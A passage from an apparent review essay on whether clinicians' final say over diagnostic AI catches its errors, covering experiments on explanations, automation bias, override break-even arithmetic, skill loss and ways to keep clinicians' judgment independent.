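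When correct advice came with a relatively poor explanation, participants were 6.6 points less accurate with heat maps than with text. A misplaced red patch apparently made them doubt a correct diagnosis more than a faulty sentence did. The public showed the same pattern in the experiment on moles and melanoma, following correct advice more readily with a poor written explanation than with a poor heat map.

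Such doubt can be reasonable, as it was with the red patch over a patient's shoulder. In Kayser and colleagues' experiment, wrong advice generally came with worse explanations, so a poor explanation was a reason to be suspicious. For another X-ray, the AI wrongly suggested that part of a lung had collapsed, and poor explanations helped participants notice the mistake.

Spitzer and colleagues' experiment with radiologists provides weaker evidence of the same effect. When a standard answer contained the right diagnosis, the radiologists accepted it 90.1% of the time if the explanation was also right and 81.2% if the explanation was wrong. For ranked lists, the rates were 87.7% and 75.0%. Acceptance did not drop in this way with step-by-step reasoning. These comparisons involve different patients, though, and the AI may have given wrong explanations in cases that were also harder for radiologists.

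### Why the results differ

The table gives the results for right and wrong advice. For Jabbour and colleagues, these columns give results for the reasonably accurate model and the biased one.

| Experiment | Participants | AI accuracy | Comparison | Right advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabbour and colleagues | 457 hospital clinicians | One fairly accurate model, one biased | Heat map against none | Accuracy +4.4 against +2.9 points | Accuracy about −9 against −11.3 points |
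| Kayser and colleagues | 85 doctors and medical students | 70% | Text against heat map | Text 6.6 points more accurate when explanations were poor | Text 6.2 points less accurate |
| Xu and colleagues | 623 members of the public | 83% | Text against bare prediction | Accuracy +13.4 against +8.6 points | Accuracy −21.1 against −14.6 points |
| Xu and colleagues | 153 primary care physicians | 79% | Text against bare prediction | Accuracy +17.7 against +25.8 points (all advice) | Changes of 0 to 2 points |
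| Khanna and colleagues | 257 medical students | 73% | Reasons against none | Accuracy 6.3 points higher | Accuracy 4.9 points lower |
| Spitzer and colleagues | 101 radiologists | 80%, 75% and 65% | Step-by-step, standard and ranked list | Accepted 91–94%, 81–90% and 75–88% | Accepted 30%, 25–31% and 63–80% |
| Teng and colleagues | 111 medical students | Set by the researchers | Explained advice against no AI | 23% correct against 21% | 9% correct against 21% |
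| Mishra and colleagues | 240 used-car buyers | 75% | Reasons against none | Accepted 75% against 70% | Accepted 62% against 60% |

Part of the variation comes from how many right answers people could lose. Members of the public, who judged about 70% of the moles correctly unaided, could lose far more accuracy than physicians who recognised about one skin disease in nine. Khanna and colleagues found a similar contrast among medical students. Explanations of wrong advice reduced accuracy by 12.4 points among the most capable students who were suitably unsure of themselves, and by much less among overconfident students with less ability. The capable students may have lost more because they had more right answers to lose, rather than because they were more gullible.

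Expertise may still protect clinicians, but these experiments don't establish that it does. The best evidence is the difference between students and physicians who judged the same skin photographs, but the measure used mixes deference with skill. Training doesn't guarantee protection either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI and still did worse when ChatGPT's suggestions contained deliberate errors.

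The format of an explanation also matters. Kayser and colleagues and Xu and colleagues compared text with pictures or predictions alone, and found that text persuaded non-specialists most. Spitzer and colleagues compared three kinds of text but had no group that saw a diagnosis without text, so their result doesn't contradict the finding that text increases acceptance of wrong advice.

The earlier break-even calculation can be applied to these results. If an explanation adds $G$ to people's accuracy when the AI is right and costs them $L$ when it is wrong, the break-even point is

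$$q = \frac{L}{G+L}.$$

For members of the public who saw text instead of a bare prediction, $G$ is 4.8 points and $L$ is 6.5 points, so the break-even accuracy is about 58%. For Khanna and colleagues' students, it is 44%, or 52% using the figures in the other version of the paper. The AIs in these two experiments were right 83% and 73% of the time, so the explanations improved overall accuracy even though they made the AIs' errors more harmful. A hospital's AI might be right less often. Only 34% to 53% of the flags that Chapagai and colleagues examined were right. If text made members of the public equally willing to accept flags like those, it would lower their accuracy.

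Finally, the tasks differed in how easily people could check the advice. The physicians who diagnosed skin diseases had one photograph and no history, so they couldn't ask about a tick bite. A doctor at the bedside who takes the breathless woman's temperature and looks at her ankles has more chances to discover that "pneumonia" is wrong.

An explanation can encourage a clinician to check the AI's advice against the image. Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, asked 56 medical students and doctors whether chest X-rays showed fluid around the lungs. The AI's advice was right for 18 of the 24 X-rays. Half the participants could open a card that listed where to look and which signs to look for, but gave no further verdict. When the advice was wrong, those who had the card looked back and forth between the advice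 and the X-ray more often, and spent longer on the X-ray. The main results concern eye movements, so they don't show whether the card led to more correct diagnoses. But the card gave people something to check, and neither a heat map over the wrong bones nor a fluent argument for melanoma had prompted people to check the image.

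## Whether the clinician's final say catches the AI's errors

The argument that the clinician's final say makes diagnosis safer has four premises: diagnostic AI makes mistakes, clinicians can detect enough of those mistakes to matter, they reject little correct advice while doing so, and they will keep the skills this takes once AI is part of everyday work. The first premise is undisputed, but the other three are claims about how clinicians behave, and researchers have tested each of them.

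### How many errors a clinician has to fix

A clinician who can overrule an AI may correct its errors, but may also replace a correct diagnosis with a wrong one. Suppose an AI diagnoses 90 of 100 patients correctly. The clinician corrects 5 of its 10 errors but changes 9 of its 90 correct diagnoses to wrong ones. That leaves 86 patients with the right diagnosis, four fewer than if nobody could overrule the AI. This happens even though she can tell good advice from bad, accepting 90% of the AI's correct diagnoses and only half of its wrong ones.

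More generally, let $q$ be the share of cases in which the AI is right, $e$ the share of its errors that the clinician corrects, and $s$ the share of its right recommendations that she replaces with wrong ones. Her final accuracy is

$$q + e(1-q) - sq,$$

which is higher than the AI's own accuracy only if

$$\frac{e}{s} > \frac{q}{1-q}.$$

To do more good than harm when the AI is right 80% of the time, she must be more than four times as likely to correct an error as to reject a right answer. The ratio must exceed nine when the AI is right 90% of the time, and 99 when it is right 99% of the time. The table shows the same clinician working with increasingly accurate AI. The last column gives the share of right answers she could reject without doing net harm if she still corrected half the errors.

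| AI right, out of 100 | Errors she fixes | Right answers she spoils | Final number right | Right advice she can afford to reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20 | 6 | 74 | 33% |
| 80 | 10 | 8 | 82 | 12.5% |
| 90 | 5 | 9 | 86 | 5.6% |
| 95 | 2.5 | 9.5 | 88 | 2.6% |
| 99 | 0.5 | 9.9 | 89.6 | 0.5% |

The clinician's overrides stop helping once the AI is right more than about 83% of the time, even though she is no worse at her job than before. The table may even overstate how well she catches errors, because the errors that remain in a very accurate system are probably harder to spot than the ones its developers have removed.

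The calculation treats all errors as equally harmful, although some do more harm than others. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the clinician's overrides do more good than harm when the errors she fixes are on average more than 1.8 times as harmful as those she causes.

If this clinician diagnoses 75 of the 100 patients correctly on her own and 86 with the AI, the hospital was right to buy the software. But to justify her power to overrule the AI, she has to get more patients right with its help than it would have alone.

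### Whether clinicians notice the errors

Dratsch and colleagues ran an early test in 2023, one of nine studies that Sánchez appraises in detail. They asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms on the standard scale of how suspicious an image looks, and showed them a suggested grade that supposedly came from an AI. After ten practice images with correct suggestions, the radiologists read 40 more, including 12 for which the researchers had deliberately made the suggestion wrong. Radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct grade about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct 20% of the time, the moderately experienced 25% and the very experienced 46%.

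Anyone who copied the AI's suggestions would have been right on 28 of the 40 mammograms, or 70%. The results imply that the very experienced radiologists were right on about 71% and the least experienced on about 62%. So even with a rather inaccurate AI, only the very experienced radiologists did better than copying it, and only by about one percentage point. With an AI that was right 90% of the time, they would have been right on about 79%. Some of these mistakes would have made little difference to a patient, though, because neighbouring grades on the scale can be close. The radiologists also did not read the same images without suggestions, so it is unclear how many of the 12 mammograms the AI got wrong they would have misjudged anyway.

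*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compared how nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI. On the scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called 63% unremarkable when working alone, but only 23% when they saw the false mark. The rate fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and did not change for very experienced readers. There were only about three readers at each level, so the result for the most experienced group may reflect those individuals as much as their experience.

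Qazi and colleagues' *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the trial in Pakistan, mentioned earlier, of 44 physicians whose training in AI had covered how to evaluate a language model's output. Each had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. Half the physicians had sound recommendations for every case. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three cases. *When you work with intelligent machines* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one of these errors. A 55-year-old woman had trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids and antibodies typical of myasthenia gravis, a treatable disorder of the link between nerves and muscles. The AI suggested ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves, and cited an electrical muscle test that did not appear in the case.

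Physicians given sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. Their first-choice diagnoses were right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. All the physicians had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it helped. It does show that the course didn't fully protect them from flawed advice.

The second pair of figures looks worse than it is, because only half of the flawed group's cases contained an error. If those physicians did as well as the others on their three sound cases, they were right on about 62% of the flawed ones, so they avoided most of the planted errors. The group with sound advice got 9.5% of cases wrong despite having the right answer available. Under the condition above, these rates suggest that such physicians would improve on an AI that was right less than about 87% of the time and do worse than a more accurate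 one. That threshold is very rough, because it comes from 44 people and six cases, and the planted errors may have been easier or harder to catch than a model's natural ones.

Junior clinicians did much worse at finding false statements that a language model had produced itself. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) reports a September 2026 study of simulated encounters in which they detected only 15.8% of the false statements in medical information written by GPT-4o. About 13% of the clinicians caught none, and they were no more alert when the stakes were higher. Ashoo, a physician, explains why checking is hard. Clinicians can easily see whether a cited paper exists, but they need longer to check whether the model's account of it is accurate, and longer still to judge whether the conclusion follows from all the papers together and suits the patient.

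### Whether they reject too much right advice

Clinicians who accept too many errors may also reject too much good advice. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (October 2026) provides the clearest recent evidence. Clinicians in that study usually adopted the AI's answer when it differed from their own, but they overrode it 104 times. They were right in 33 of those cases and wrong in 71, though the AI may also have been wrong in some of the 71. If the AI was right in at least half of those 71 cases, the clinicians would have done better never to override it.

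In 33 assessments, clinicians first gave a correct diagnosis that matched the AI's, then changed it to a wrong one. These losses alone cancel out the 33 successful overrides. Professors were right in 42% of their overrides and senior residents in 47%, which implies about 17% for junior residents. With the AI's help, clinicians corrected 384 of their initial errors and abandoned only 46 right answers. Their own diagnoses therefore improved greatly, but their final say made the results little or no more accurate than the AI's diagnoses.

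Some experts barely respond to the AI. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, cardiologists reported on ultrasound measurements of a narrowed heart valve. The AI identified every severe case, while the cardiologists working alone misdiagnosed 20.6% of them, mostly cases of a type in which one of the usual measurements looks reassuring. Their reports changed little after they saw the AI's assessment, and the most experienced cardiologists changed theirs least. The researchers had selected the cases, so the ordinary rate of missed disease is probably lower. But the experience that helped readers reject false aneurysms may have made these cardiologists less likely to accept the AI's correct diagnoses.

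Clinicians can give an AI's output less weight than it deserves, which the radiology researcher Pranav Rajpurkar calls automation neglect. According to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, his team gave 227 radiologists chest X-rays to read. The AI alone was better than 78% of them at separating X-rays with a finding from those without, yet its help did not make the radiologists more accurate on average. It improved their accuracy when they were unsure and the AI was confident, but reduced it when the AI was unsure.

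Trials of language models have produced similar results. In an experiment on managing patients, part of an April 2026 study in *Science*, physicians scored 34% without AI and 41% with GPT-4, while GPT-4 alone scored 42%. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield, who highlighted these results in comments collected by the Science Media Centre, suggests that doctors may have deferred to the model without realising it. But physicians would have had the same scores if they had corrected about as many of the model's errors as they introduced, so the averages can't show which happened. In another 2026 trial, by Everett and colleagues, 70 physicians did better on written cases with AI than with conventional resources, but *AI Consilium* (2026) notes that they showed no automatic advantage over the AI alone.

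The gap between the AI alone and physicians using it was wider in the trial that began this line of research. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave some physicians access to GPT-4 and others only their usual resources. Those with GPT-4 scored 76% and the rest 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians had to write their own questions to the model, while the researchers wrote the prompt when the model worked alone, so part of the gap reflects skill at prompting. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) adds that many participants in such studies had never used an advanced language model, though this explains less of the gap as doctors get used to them.

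All these results fit the rising bar in the table. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises, combined 106 experiments from medicine and other fields. It measured differences in standard deviations so that tasks scored in different ways could be compared. People working with AI did 0.64 better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Which of them was stronger mattered most. The combination beat both by 0.46 where people outperformed the AI, but did 0.54 worse than the AI alone where the AI was stronger.

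The argument that a clinician's final say makes AI diagnosis safer assumes that clinicians rarely reject correct advice. This assumption is the weakest part of the argument, at least for tasks that AI already does better than clinicians. It also gets the least attention, perhaps because hospitals notice the AI's mistakes more readily than the correct advice their doctors rejected.

### Microsoft's simulated patients

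How often AI diagnoses better than clinicians depends on the cases. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that uses language models to simulate a panel of physicians, and announced it in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026). The AI and the physicians began each case with a short summary and had to ask for any further history, examination findings or test results, whereas most evaluations provide all the facts at once. A second program held the full record and disclosed only what they asked for, and the researchers added up the cost of the tests.

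EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) describes the test's two parts. On 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO found the right diagnosis 83% of the time. Physicians did so 36% of the time with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%. A version designed to order fewer expensive tests still got 81% of the hard cases right.

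With differences this large, overrides seem unlikely to help on cases like these. Suppose a physician could solve 36% of the hard cases that the AI got wrong, the same share she solves overall. She would fix about 6 of its 17 errors in every 100 cases, so her overrides would improve accuracy only if she rejected less than about 7% of its right answers. On the emergency cases, the same reasoning gives a limit of about 12%. Results from the ear study and Qazi's trial suggest that physicians would find it hard to stay within such limits. However, Microsoft did not test physicians working with MAI-DxO, so nobody yet knows how their overrides would have affected its accuracy.

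The simulation also left out much of what doctors do. Each case came from an existing record, so a person had already noticed the rash or asked about the trip abroad before the AI could request that information. The program that answered questions didn't simulate how patients forget which medicines they take, understate their drinking, or tell the nurse and the doctor different things. Every hard case had a known answer because a journal had published it, while many patients in emergency departments go home without a firm diagnosis. The physicians worked alone, without the specialists they would normally call about a baffling patient. Since nobody received treatment, the scores don't show whether anyone's health would have improved.

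AI has also done well on real records. In the April 2026 *Science* study, OpenAI's o1 identified the diagnosis at triage for 67% of 76 emergency patients, compared with 55% and 50% for two attending physicians. That narrower lead came from one elite hospital, and the AI still read notes that staff had written. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO directly, and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent assessments.

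### Whether clinicians keep the skill

A clinician who meets the condition today may no longer meet it after five years of working with AI. For example, she might still reject 10% of the AI's correct diagnoses but correct only 30% of its errors, down from 50%. If the AI got 90 of 100 cases right, she would then end up with 84 correct diagnoses instead of 86.

The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. Sánchez reviews a study of colonoscopies done without AI, before and after clinics began using it routinely. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. This drop of about a fifth is worrying because a doctor who finds fewer growths on her own is less likely to see one that the software has missed. But the patients or the workload may also have changed between the two periods, and Sánchez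 treats the result as a signal that needs confirming.

Students who learn with AI may never acquire the skill. Bihorac describes an experiment in China whose analysis included 389 fourth-year medical students. Some could ask an AI for answers, some used an AI that only asked them to explain their reasoning, and others practised without AI. A week after the researchers withdrew both tools, the students faced one difficult case. Of those who had used the questioning AI, 24.6% solved it, compared with 14.4% of those who could ask for answers and 9% of those who had practised without AI. Access to answers therefore does not seem to have damaged their learning. One case is thin evidence, but it suggests that the effect on skill depends on what the software requires its user to do.

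In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, Tanner (2026) reports a more relaxed view from Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and hospital executive. He once worried that surgeons trained in keyhole and robotic techniques would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says, the technology can handle many of those complications without open surgery. Doctors may likewise lose some diagnostic skills because those skills are no longer needed.

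Clinicians need diagnostic skill to catch the AI's errors, so their final say becomes a weaker safeguard if that skill fades. AI may well become so reliable that doctors can safely forget how to read an X-ray, but then patients would no longer need a doctor to check its reading. As long as patients need that check, doctors have to keep the skill.

### The case for removing the override in some tasks

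One response to this evidence is to stop asking clinicians to review every case. Rajpurkar proposes that AI read the cases it is confident about and that clinicians handle the rest, seeing the AI's advice only when they are unsure.

An invented example shows why this could work better than either extreme. Suppose the AI that diagnoses 90 of 100 patients correctly is confident about 70 of the 100. It gets 68 of those 70 right, and 22 of the other 30. If the clinician from the earlier example reviews all 100, the total is 86 correct diagnoses. If she reviews only the 30 uncertain ones, she fixes 4 of the AI's 8 errors there and wrongly changes about 2 of its 22 right answers, for a total of about 92. She does better with the same skill because she no longer overrides the AI where it is nearly always right. She also has more than three times as long for each patient she reviews.

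The drawback is that nobody rechecks the two patients about whom the AI was confident and wrong. The scheme also depends on the AI's confidence being meaningful at the hospital that uses it. Chapagai and colleagues found that many confident flags were false at a new hospital, and letting such flags take effect unreviewed would harm many people. Removing the override therefore makes most sense for narrow tasks where the hospital has measured the software's errors on its own patients and a missed case is likely to be discovered before it does much harm. Screening for diabetic eye disease fits these conditions better than diagnosing a breathless patient at night.

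In *The BMJ* in May 2026, Toro-Tobon and colleagues argued that the standard arrangement of putting a "clinician in the loop" moves responsibility for safety from developers to doctors and is not a reliable failsafe. Engineers devised the idea, and regulators adopted it because it offers reassurance while letting AI spread quickly. But it rests on what they call a fragile assumption, that clinicians already at the limits of their time and attention can also find the errors of complex software and fit its output to each patient's circumstances. A *Lancet* viewpoint by Abulibdeh and colleagues in June was harsher. It said that such oversight "often collapses into superficial reviews and cursory approvals", as quoted in HIFA's *Who's really in the loop?* (2026).

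The evidence on missed errors supports both criticisms, but neither implies that the AI should decide alone. If clinicians can't make up for unsafe software, developers and regulators have more reason to test it before it reaches a hospital, whoever has the final say. Removing the clinician's override while leaving the software untested would take away a weak safeguard without replacing it.

A milder response is to fix the arrangement. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* describes a commentary by van de Sande and colleagues, who agree that a clinician's involvement alone isn't meaningful oversight. Their conditions for meaningful oversight largely match those for effective authority. But a clinician could meet them all and still change more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. The physicians in Qazi's study had about 12 minutes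 for each case, had relevant training and were completely free to disagree, yet the group given sound advice still missed almost one diagnosis in ten.

### What clinicians can add

AI seems to be stronger than clinicians on diseases that are rare among patients but well described in the textbooks and case reports on which language models are trained. Defenders of the final say often reply that people cope better with unusual cases, but they don't distinguish these diseases from other unusual cases. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) followed five junior specialists and found that AI steadied their accuracy most for rare diseases, where they were weakest without it, though they sometimes abandoned a correct diagnosis for the AI's wrong one. MAI-DxO's results on the journal's hard cases, many of them rare, are further evidence against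 the defenders' claim.

Other cases differ from the software's training data, such as images from a new scanner or patients with an infection that appeared last month. The argument for the clinician's final say is stronger here, because a doctor who has never seen the new infection may still recognise that it fits nothing she knows, while an image classifier has to choose from a fixed list. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), a study of experts who mark brief awakenings in sleep recordings, gives this as a reason for keeping people involved. The study did not test this, and its experts usually failed to beat the AI at marking individual awakenings. But those who used a transparent version of the AI for quality control often beat it on the number of awakenings per night, which a doctor is more likely to act on.

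When software fails on unfamiliar data, it fails in the same way for every patient it affects. Doctors make different mistakes from one another, but one badly set threshold can make the software miss fluid in the lungs of everyone the hospital X-rays that month. When the AI works properly, the final say of the clinician in the table reduces correct diagnoses by 4 per 100 patients. If a fault cut the AI's accuracy from 90% to 60%, her final say would instead add 14. On those figures, it improves accuracy overall if the AI is faulty more than about 22% of the time. If the hospital monitored the software and asked her to review every case only after an alarm, it could get most of the benefit while losing far fewer correct diagnoses.

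This assumes that she would keep correcting half of the errors during a failure, and clinicians may not. Sánchez describes a sepsis model that outside researchers tested after hospitals had already deployed it. Given one patient who would develop sepsis and one who would not, the model gave the higher score to the right patient only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Routine use had not exposed the problem, because a doctor sees one patient at a time and cannot easily tell a poor model from an occasional error. The researchers found it by analyzing many patients at once.

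The best reply is that clinicians can have information that the AI never receives. *Evaluating LLMs for Dynamic Multimodal Clinical Decision Making* (2026) lists the sound of the lungs through a stethoscope, the feel of an enlarged liver and the smell of ketones on the breath of some people with diabetes. The breathless woman's swollen ankles and forgotten heart tablets are further examples. A doctor who overrides "pneumonia" because of them has evidence that the software lacks, so even if she reads the X-ray no better than it does, her overrides should fall mostly on its errors, as the condition requires. In nearly all the experiments above, the clinician and the AI had the same images or the same written case, so the clinicians had no chance to show this advantage.

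The advantage doctors get from information the AI lacks may shrink with time. Strong and colleagues describe a trial in which AI analysed recordings from a digital stethoscope to look for weak hearts, and staff can type a finding such as swollen ankles into the record. But somebody has to examine the patient and realise that the swelling matters. Until software can do that, a doctor at the bedside has a better claim to overrule the AI than a radiologist who has only the image the AI analysed.

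### Field studies in which clinicians with AI did better

Defenders can also point to trials with real patients. The largest that Sánchez reviews is MASAI, in which Swedish researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their screening mammograms read with AI support or by two radiologists as usual. With AI, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0 and did 44% fewer readings. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Slightly fewer cancers appeared between screening rounds in the AI group (1.55 per 1,000 women, against 1.76), which suggests that the extra detection did not lead radiologists to miss other cancers. In a colonoscopy trial with 685 patients, doctors found an adenoma in 54.8% of patients when software marked suspicious spots on the live video, and in 40.4% without the software. Neither trial measured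 deaths from cancer.

Results were similar in simulated general practice consultations. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians included the right diagnosis among their top three in 75% of consultations with AI and 65% without. Strong and colleagues counted 87 studies that compared clinicians with and without AI, and 76 of them reported better results with AI.

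These studies show that clinicians do better with AI, but not that AI does better with clinicians, because they compare clinicians who have AI with clinicians who don't. Of the 67 such comparisons in diagnosis, 36 also reported how the AI did alone, and Strong and colleagues cite a separate analysis of 52 clinical studies in which teams rarely outperformed both the clinician and the AI. Records from everyday practice can't show whether clinicians improve on the AI either. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* describes 102,059 virtual visits in which clinicians chose a diagnosis from the AI's list 84.2% of the time and its first choice 60.9% of the time. They saw the list before choosing, so they may have agreed because the AI was right or because they followed its suggestion.

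The question hardly arises in colonoscopy because the software can't remove a growth and the doctor can look directly at whatever it marks. Checking takes seconds, and a false alarm does little harm. Researchers could properly test the clinician's final say in mammography, but they would need a third group of women in which the AI's verdict on some mammograms stood without review. They would then have to count both the cancers that radiologists would have caught and the correct AI results they would have overturned.

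## Ways to make the clinician's judgment independent

A clinician's agreement is most useful when the AI's errors haven't influenced it. A hospital can try to protect her judgment by changing when she sees the AI's advice, what information comes with it, which cases she handles or what the hospital records. Training alone doesn't seem to be enough, judging by Qazi's trial of physicians trained to use AI.

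### Diagnosis before advice

A doctor who reads "pneumonia, 80%" before examining the breathless woman may look for signs of pneumonia and stop after finding some. One remedy is to hide the advice until the doctor has recorded her own diagnosis, then let her keep or change it. Researchers call measures like this cognitive forcing, because they make people think about a case before they can accept an answer.

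In *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes*, Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023) compared this human-first order with an AI-first order. Twelve radiologists looked for abnormalities in 240 knee MRI scans, with advice from a simulated AI that was right about 80% of them. Each radiologist used both orders, and half the scans in each order came with a heat map. In the Siena experiment described earlier, 44 readers had advice that was right for 70% of 20 ECG tracings; 21 worked human-first and 23 AI-first. The table gives accuracy for the less experienced readers first, then for the more experienced readers.

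| | Knee scans | ECGs |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77%, 81% | 45%, 66% |
| Human-first | 84%, 85% | 63%, 68% |
| Human-first, with explanation | 73%, 80% | 67%, 69% |
| AI-first | 81%, 85% | 83%, 82% |
| AI-first, with explanation | 83%, 86% | 82%, 82% |

In both experiments, readers were significantly more accurate overall when the AI went first. For the knee scans, the difference came from the heat maps. Readers did as well or slightly better going first when there were no maps. With maps, radiologists who had already recorded a diagnosis did worse than they had without any AI, and they more often gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one. With only 12 radiologists, none of the differences between individual conditions was statistically significant.

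The ECG result is harder to explain. Even if trainees had accepted all the correct advice, they would have had to read 43% of the tracings with wrong advice correctly to reach 83% overall. Trainees working without AI read only 45% of all the tracings correctly. The researchers assigned readers at random and balanced the groups for expertise, but they measured unaided accuracy only in the human-first group. The AI-first readers may have been better at reading ECGs to begin with.

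Cabitza and colleagues suggest that clinicians defend a diagnosis once they have recorded it. This fits Berger and colleagues' finding that people usually kept their first answer whether the AI was right or wrong. Recording a diagnosis before seeing the AI's could therefore reduce ill-considered agreement but increase ill-considered disagreement. Xu and colleagues found that the order had no significant effect on accuracy.

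### Doctors who doubted themselves

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether recording a diagnosis first helps when the AI starts to fail. They asked 48 physicians, 18 of them final-year medical students, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing, but its advice was right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the sound and its on-screen picture came from different recordings, a further clue that something had gone wrong.

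The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, those who recorded their own answer before seeing the AI's were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. There were only two possible answers and all the advice was wrong, so the first group accepted 48% of the advice and the second 35%. The groups' results diverged significantly over the four blocks, but the gap of 13 percentage points in the last block could be due to chance. Nothing in the results suggests that recording an answer first helped.

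Before seeing the AI's answers, the physicians who answered first recognised heart sounds about as accurately at the end as at the beginning. But they became less confident in their first answers and gave up right ones after seeing the AI's. Trust in the AI fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale. Afterwards, 6 of the 48 participants mentioned that the system had become less reliable, and 18 said so when the researchers asked about changes.

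This remedy had seemed promising partly because experiments with members of the public suggested that seeing advice first biases people. But when the AI disagrees with the physician's independent opinion, she still has to decide which to believe, and having written hers down doesn't help her decide.

Schlicker and colleagues suspect that the 96% figure led physicians to question themselves instead of the AI. That would have been reasonable. Suppose a physician is right about 75 of 100 heart sounds, believes the AI is right about 96, and assumes that their errors are independent. She would expect to disagree with the AI on 27 recordings and the AI to be right on 24 of those, so she has good reason to defer to the AI on any one recording where they disagree.

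The number of disagreements would have been a better warning. At her level of skill, she would disagree with the AI on about three of the first ten recordings and seven or eight of the last ten. People who judge one case at a time may not notice such a change, but a computer that stores their first answers could easily count the disagreements.

The physicians also knew only the patient's sex and age group and where on the chest the recording came from, and they couldn't examine anyone or order an ultrasound of the heart. An initial diagnosis may be more useful on a ward, where a disagreement can prompt a test that settles it. Making an initial diagnosis may also help doctors keep their skills, as Schlicker and colleagues point out, though it takes more time.

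### Keeping the first diagnosis from the software

A clinician who records her diagnosis first can also influence the AI. If a language model reads "probable pneumonia" in her notes, it may repeat her diagnosis, and she may then take its answer as confirmation.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested 70 clinicians, with either the AI or the clinician giving an opinion first and the AI then writing a synthesis of the two. According to a summary of the trial by Everett and colleagues, accuracy was 85% when the AI went first, 82% when the clinician did, and 75% with conventional resources. The order had a much larger effect on how closely the AI matched the clinician, even though the AI was instructed to reason independently. The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* reports that,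 in a sample of 58 cases, the AI's answer contained all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the clinician went first, but only 3% when the AI did.

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, had 21 versions of eight language models diagnose 61 published cases, first alone and then with a clinician's list of possible diagnoses and next steps. When the list left out the right diagnosis, the models were on average 5.4 percentage points less likely to include it than when they worked alone. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o, an older model, while Gemini 3 Pro hardly changed. On average, the models also repeated about 32% of the clinician's suggestions that experts had judged potentially fatal.

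When researchers told three models that the clinician was unsure, the models regained the accuracy they had lost. A hospital could also let the AI diagnose the patient before anyone enters an opinion, and show neither diagnosis until both are complete. This is easy for an X-ray. It is harder for a language model that works from the patient's notes, because those notes often contain an earlier doctor's diagnosis.

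### Evidence for and against each diagnosis

Evaluative AI, one remedy for one-sided explanations, shows the evidence for and against several diagnoses instead of giving a verdict. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) gives the example of a skin lesion. The software rules out unlikely conditions, then lists the evidence for and against each of the few plausible ones, such as melanoma and basal cell carcinoma, and leaves the choice to the clinician.

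*Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a working tool of this kind for skin cancer, which uses a measure called weight of evidence. In its simplest form, the weight a finding gives to pneumonia over heart failure is

$$W = \log_2 \frac{P(\text{finding given pneumonia})}{P(\text{finding given heart failure})}.$$

A positive weight favours pneumonia and a negative one favours heart failure. Suppose 80% of patients with pneumonia and 20% of those with heart failure have a fever, while 10% and 50% respectively have swollen ankles. A fever then has a weight of +2 and swollen ankles about −2.3. If the breathless woman has both, and the two findings are otherwise unrelated, the weights nearly cancel. Her doctor can see from this that she needs another test. An explanation that mentioned only the fever would have hidden that need.

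Experiments on this idea have had mixed results. In *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), people who saw evidence for and against each option relied on wrong advice significantly less than people who saw a recommendation. They also made better decisions in about the same time. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found no significant improvement in decisions, and its participants made little use of the evidence. The system showed evidence only on request, which may partly explain this. A tired doctor could also skip an optional panel, so a hospital that wants doctors to see the evidence against a diagnosis should probably display it by default.

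### Stated uncertainty

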